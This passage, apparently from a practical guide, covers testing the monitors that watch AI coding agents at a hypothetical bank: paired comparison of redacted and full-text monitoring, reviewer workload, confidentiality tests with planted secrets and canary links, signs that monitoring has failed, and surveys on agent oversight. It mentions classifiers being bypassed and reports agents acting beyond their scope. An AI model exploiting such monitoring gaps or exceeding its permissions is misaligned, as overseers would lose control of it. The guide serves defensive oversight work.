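The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 15 points, give or take about 7.

But the samples aren't independent, because both monitors read the same 200 transcripts. Some attacks are obvious and some are subtle, whichever version a monitor reads. With separate samples, one monitor might do better only because it happened to get easier attacks. Using the same transcripts removes that source of chance, and the bank can concentrate on the cases where the results differ:

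| | Caught with redacted text | Missed with redacted text |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught with full text** | 146 | 34 |
| **Missed with full text** | 4 | 16 |

The difference is still (34 − 4) ÷ 200 = 15 points, but the standard error is now:

√(34 + 4 − (34 − 4)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.9 points

Pairing narrows the interval to about 5.7 points either way, which could change the decision. Suppose the bank had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 9 points. The first interval, from 7.7 to 22.3, would not settle whether the loss from redaction is too large. The paired interval, from 9.3 to 20.7, shows that it is. The improvement depends on how often the two results agree. If they were unrelated, the bank would expect about 60 disagreements instead of 38, and pairing wouldn't narrow the interval.

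The disagreements are also worth reading. Anthropic's study paired its results in the same way and found 800 commands that its classifier blocked but a person approved, and six that the classifier allowed but a person rejected. At the bank, reading the 34 attacks that were missed only after redaction would show what the redaction removed. If most of them involved wrong addresses, the bank could mark which placeholders stand for approved addresses.

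It should then test the change on attacks that nobody used to design it. For example, after Apollo Research found ways past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic improved it, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

### Counting what reaches a person

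A flag achieves nothing if a later filter discards it or a reviewer dismisses it, which is why GovAI wants companies to report every stage. The bank follows each of the 200 attacks to the end. These results are invented:

| Arrangement | Flagged at first | Reached a reviewer | Reviewer acted | Transcripts that left the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, full text | 180 | 172 | 150 | 2,200 in full |
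| Hosted, redacted | 150 | 143 | 122 | 2,200 redacted |
| Local | 146 | 146 | 128 | None |
| Local with escalation | 176 | 158 | 138 | 376 with placeholders |

Escalation initially flagged only four fewer attacks than the full-text monitor, but reviewers acted on 12 fewer because the hosted monitor dismissed some real attacks that the local one had passed on. The redacted monitor's small lead over the local one also disappears in the attacks reviewers acted on, though a gap of a few attacks could easily be chance. For internal code, the bank might accept missing 12 more attacks in return for sending out 83% fewer transcripts. For restricted code, the local monitor is 22 attacks behind the full-text monitor, which is a good reason to put the tightest limits on agents working on that code.

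Reviewers who know they are being tested will be unusually alert. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known failures in the ordinary queue and comparing what reviewers catch there with what they catch when they have enough time. The bank could plant five a week. Its reviewers would also have to get through about 200 false alarms a week, so any difference will probably come from the workload. Whoever runs the test has to list the planted cases where reviewers can't see them, so that nobody suspends a developer over an invented attack.

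### Testing confidentiality

The bank also has to check that its data goes only where the table of classes allows. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends turning each promise into a specific sequence of events with a result that somebody can observe. "We delete transcripts after 30 days", for instance, becomes "a marker planted today must not appear in any of these six places in 31 days". The bank runs five tests of this kind:

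1. **Dummy secrets.** Testers plant 300 fake passwords and account numbers in files, database rows, command output and the developer's instructions, then search everything that leaves the bank. If none gets out, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. At the rate of pasted credentials in the CAI dataset, about 92 of the bank's weekly runs would contain one, so a 1% leak rate would expose roughly one a week.
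2. **Captured traffic.** With an intercepting proxy in place, testers run the same task in each class. A restricted run should send nothing outside. Kota also suggests pairing a public document that contains a harmless instruction with a private one that contains a marker. The marker must not turn up in an answer, a link or a tool call.
3. **Backup routes.** Testers switch off the hosted monitor, the agent's model and the local monitor in turn. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing End-to-End AI Privacy Beyond Zero Data Retention* (2026) warns that an outage can quietly move traffic to a supplier that nobody approved. *CAGE-1* (2026) says that an agent without complete audit evidence should stop, escalate or do less. The bank might let public work continue and review it later, but restricted work should stop.
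4. **Delayed access.** A prompt contains a unique web link that raises an alarm when anybody opens it. AI in Testing Daily suggests watching the link for 72 hours, but also notes that security scanners sometimes open links weeks later. Leaving the alarm on for a month costs almost nothing.
5. **Deletion.** After the deadline, testers look for their marker in the log, its backups, the alert tickets, the monitor's notes and the private table that links placeholders to real values. They can't search the provider's servers. They can try to retrieve the old run through the provider's API, but for the rest they depend on the contract and any outside audit.

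Kota advises rerunning such tests whenever the model, the access rules or the way documents enter the system changes. A provider can change its systems without telling the bank, so running them monthly is sensible too.

### How these arrangements fail

An arrangement that passes every test in January may no longer work by June. Most likely failures leave signs the bank can count.

| Failure | Sign |
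|---|---|
| Nobody reads the alerts | The oldest open alert gets older, or reviewers close alerts within seconds |
| Restricted runs go unmonitored | The monitor returns fewer verdicts than there were runs |
| Redaction hides the offence | Reviewers keep asking for originals, and planted attacks that depend on a redacted detail get through |
| Exceptions grow | The share of runs covered by an exception rises each month, and few exceptions expire |
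| Developers relabel restricted work | Requests to move repositories into the internal class increase |

It may not be obvious that a review team is overloaded until it misses a serious case. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alerts exceed that limit, the company has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

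A missing monitor is harder to notice, because it produces no alerts and so makes the agents look well behaved. Suppose the bank's local monitor runs out of memory on long transcripts and holds up urgent payment fixes, so an engineer with no bad intent tells it to skip them. The next week, the bank's systems record 3,000 restricted runs but only 2,100 verdicts. An automatic comparison of the two counts would reveal the gap within a day. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends that companies also verify monitoring coverage before they put an agent into service, and measure whether the oversight meets its deadlines.

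Exceptions tend to spread because each one saves somebody time. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. The bank can make every exception expire after 30 days and require a named person to renew it.

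The bank gives restricted repositories a weaker agent, so a team with a deadline has a reason to argue that its code is merely internal. Somebody outside the team should decide how the code is classified.

### What companies do in practice

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies couldn't yet run these tests, because they don't have complete records of what their agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action. In a survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates, 46% of companies couldn't fully track their agents' activity over the previous 30 days, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026).

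Companies also seem too confident about permissions. In the same survey, 94% were confident that their agents stayed within their intended scope, but only about a third had limited agents to the access they needed. Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope. Poireault (2026) cites a Syskit study which found that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, but Syskit sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from such a finding.

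Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Of these, 27% already let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Changing a live system is a much bigger step than acting without sign-off, which probably explains most of the gap from Zorz's 70%. Among respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61% had seen something pass the tests and then fail in front of customers. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general, but they support continued testing after release.

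Goldman Sachs restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026). Traders and bankers who had used the tools to monitor client trading lost access. Goldman cited productivity and risk management and did not link the decision to any incident. Fewer users mean fewer runs to watch, and the remaining users, all engineers, are better able to judge what an agent is doing.

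However, people who lose a tool may find another. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, 31% of whom reported unapproved AI tools in use. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and said "blocking access doesn't work". If a trader at the bank did the same with a personal account, the bank would have no transcript to monitor. It would have to look for other signs, such as network traffic to AI services it hasn't approved, and offer the trader a monitored tool that does the job.
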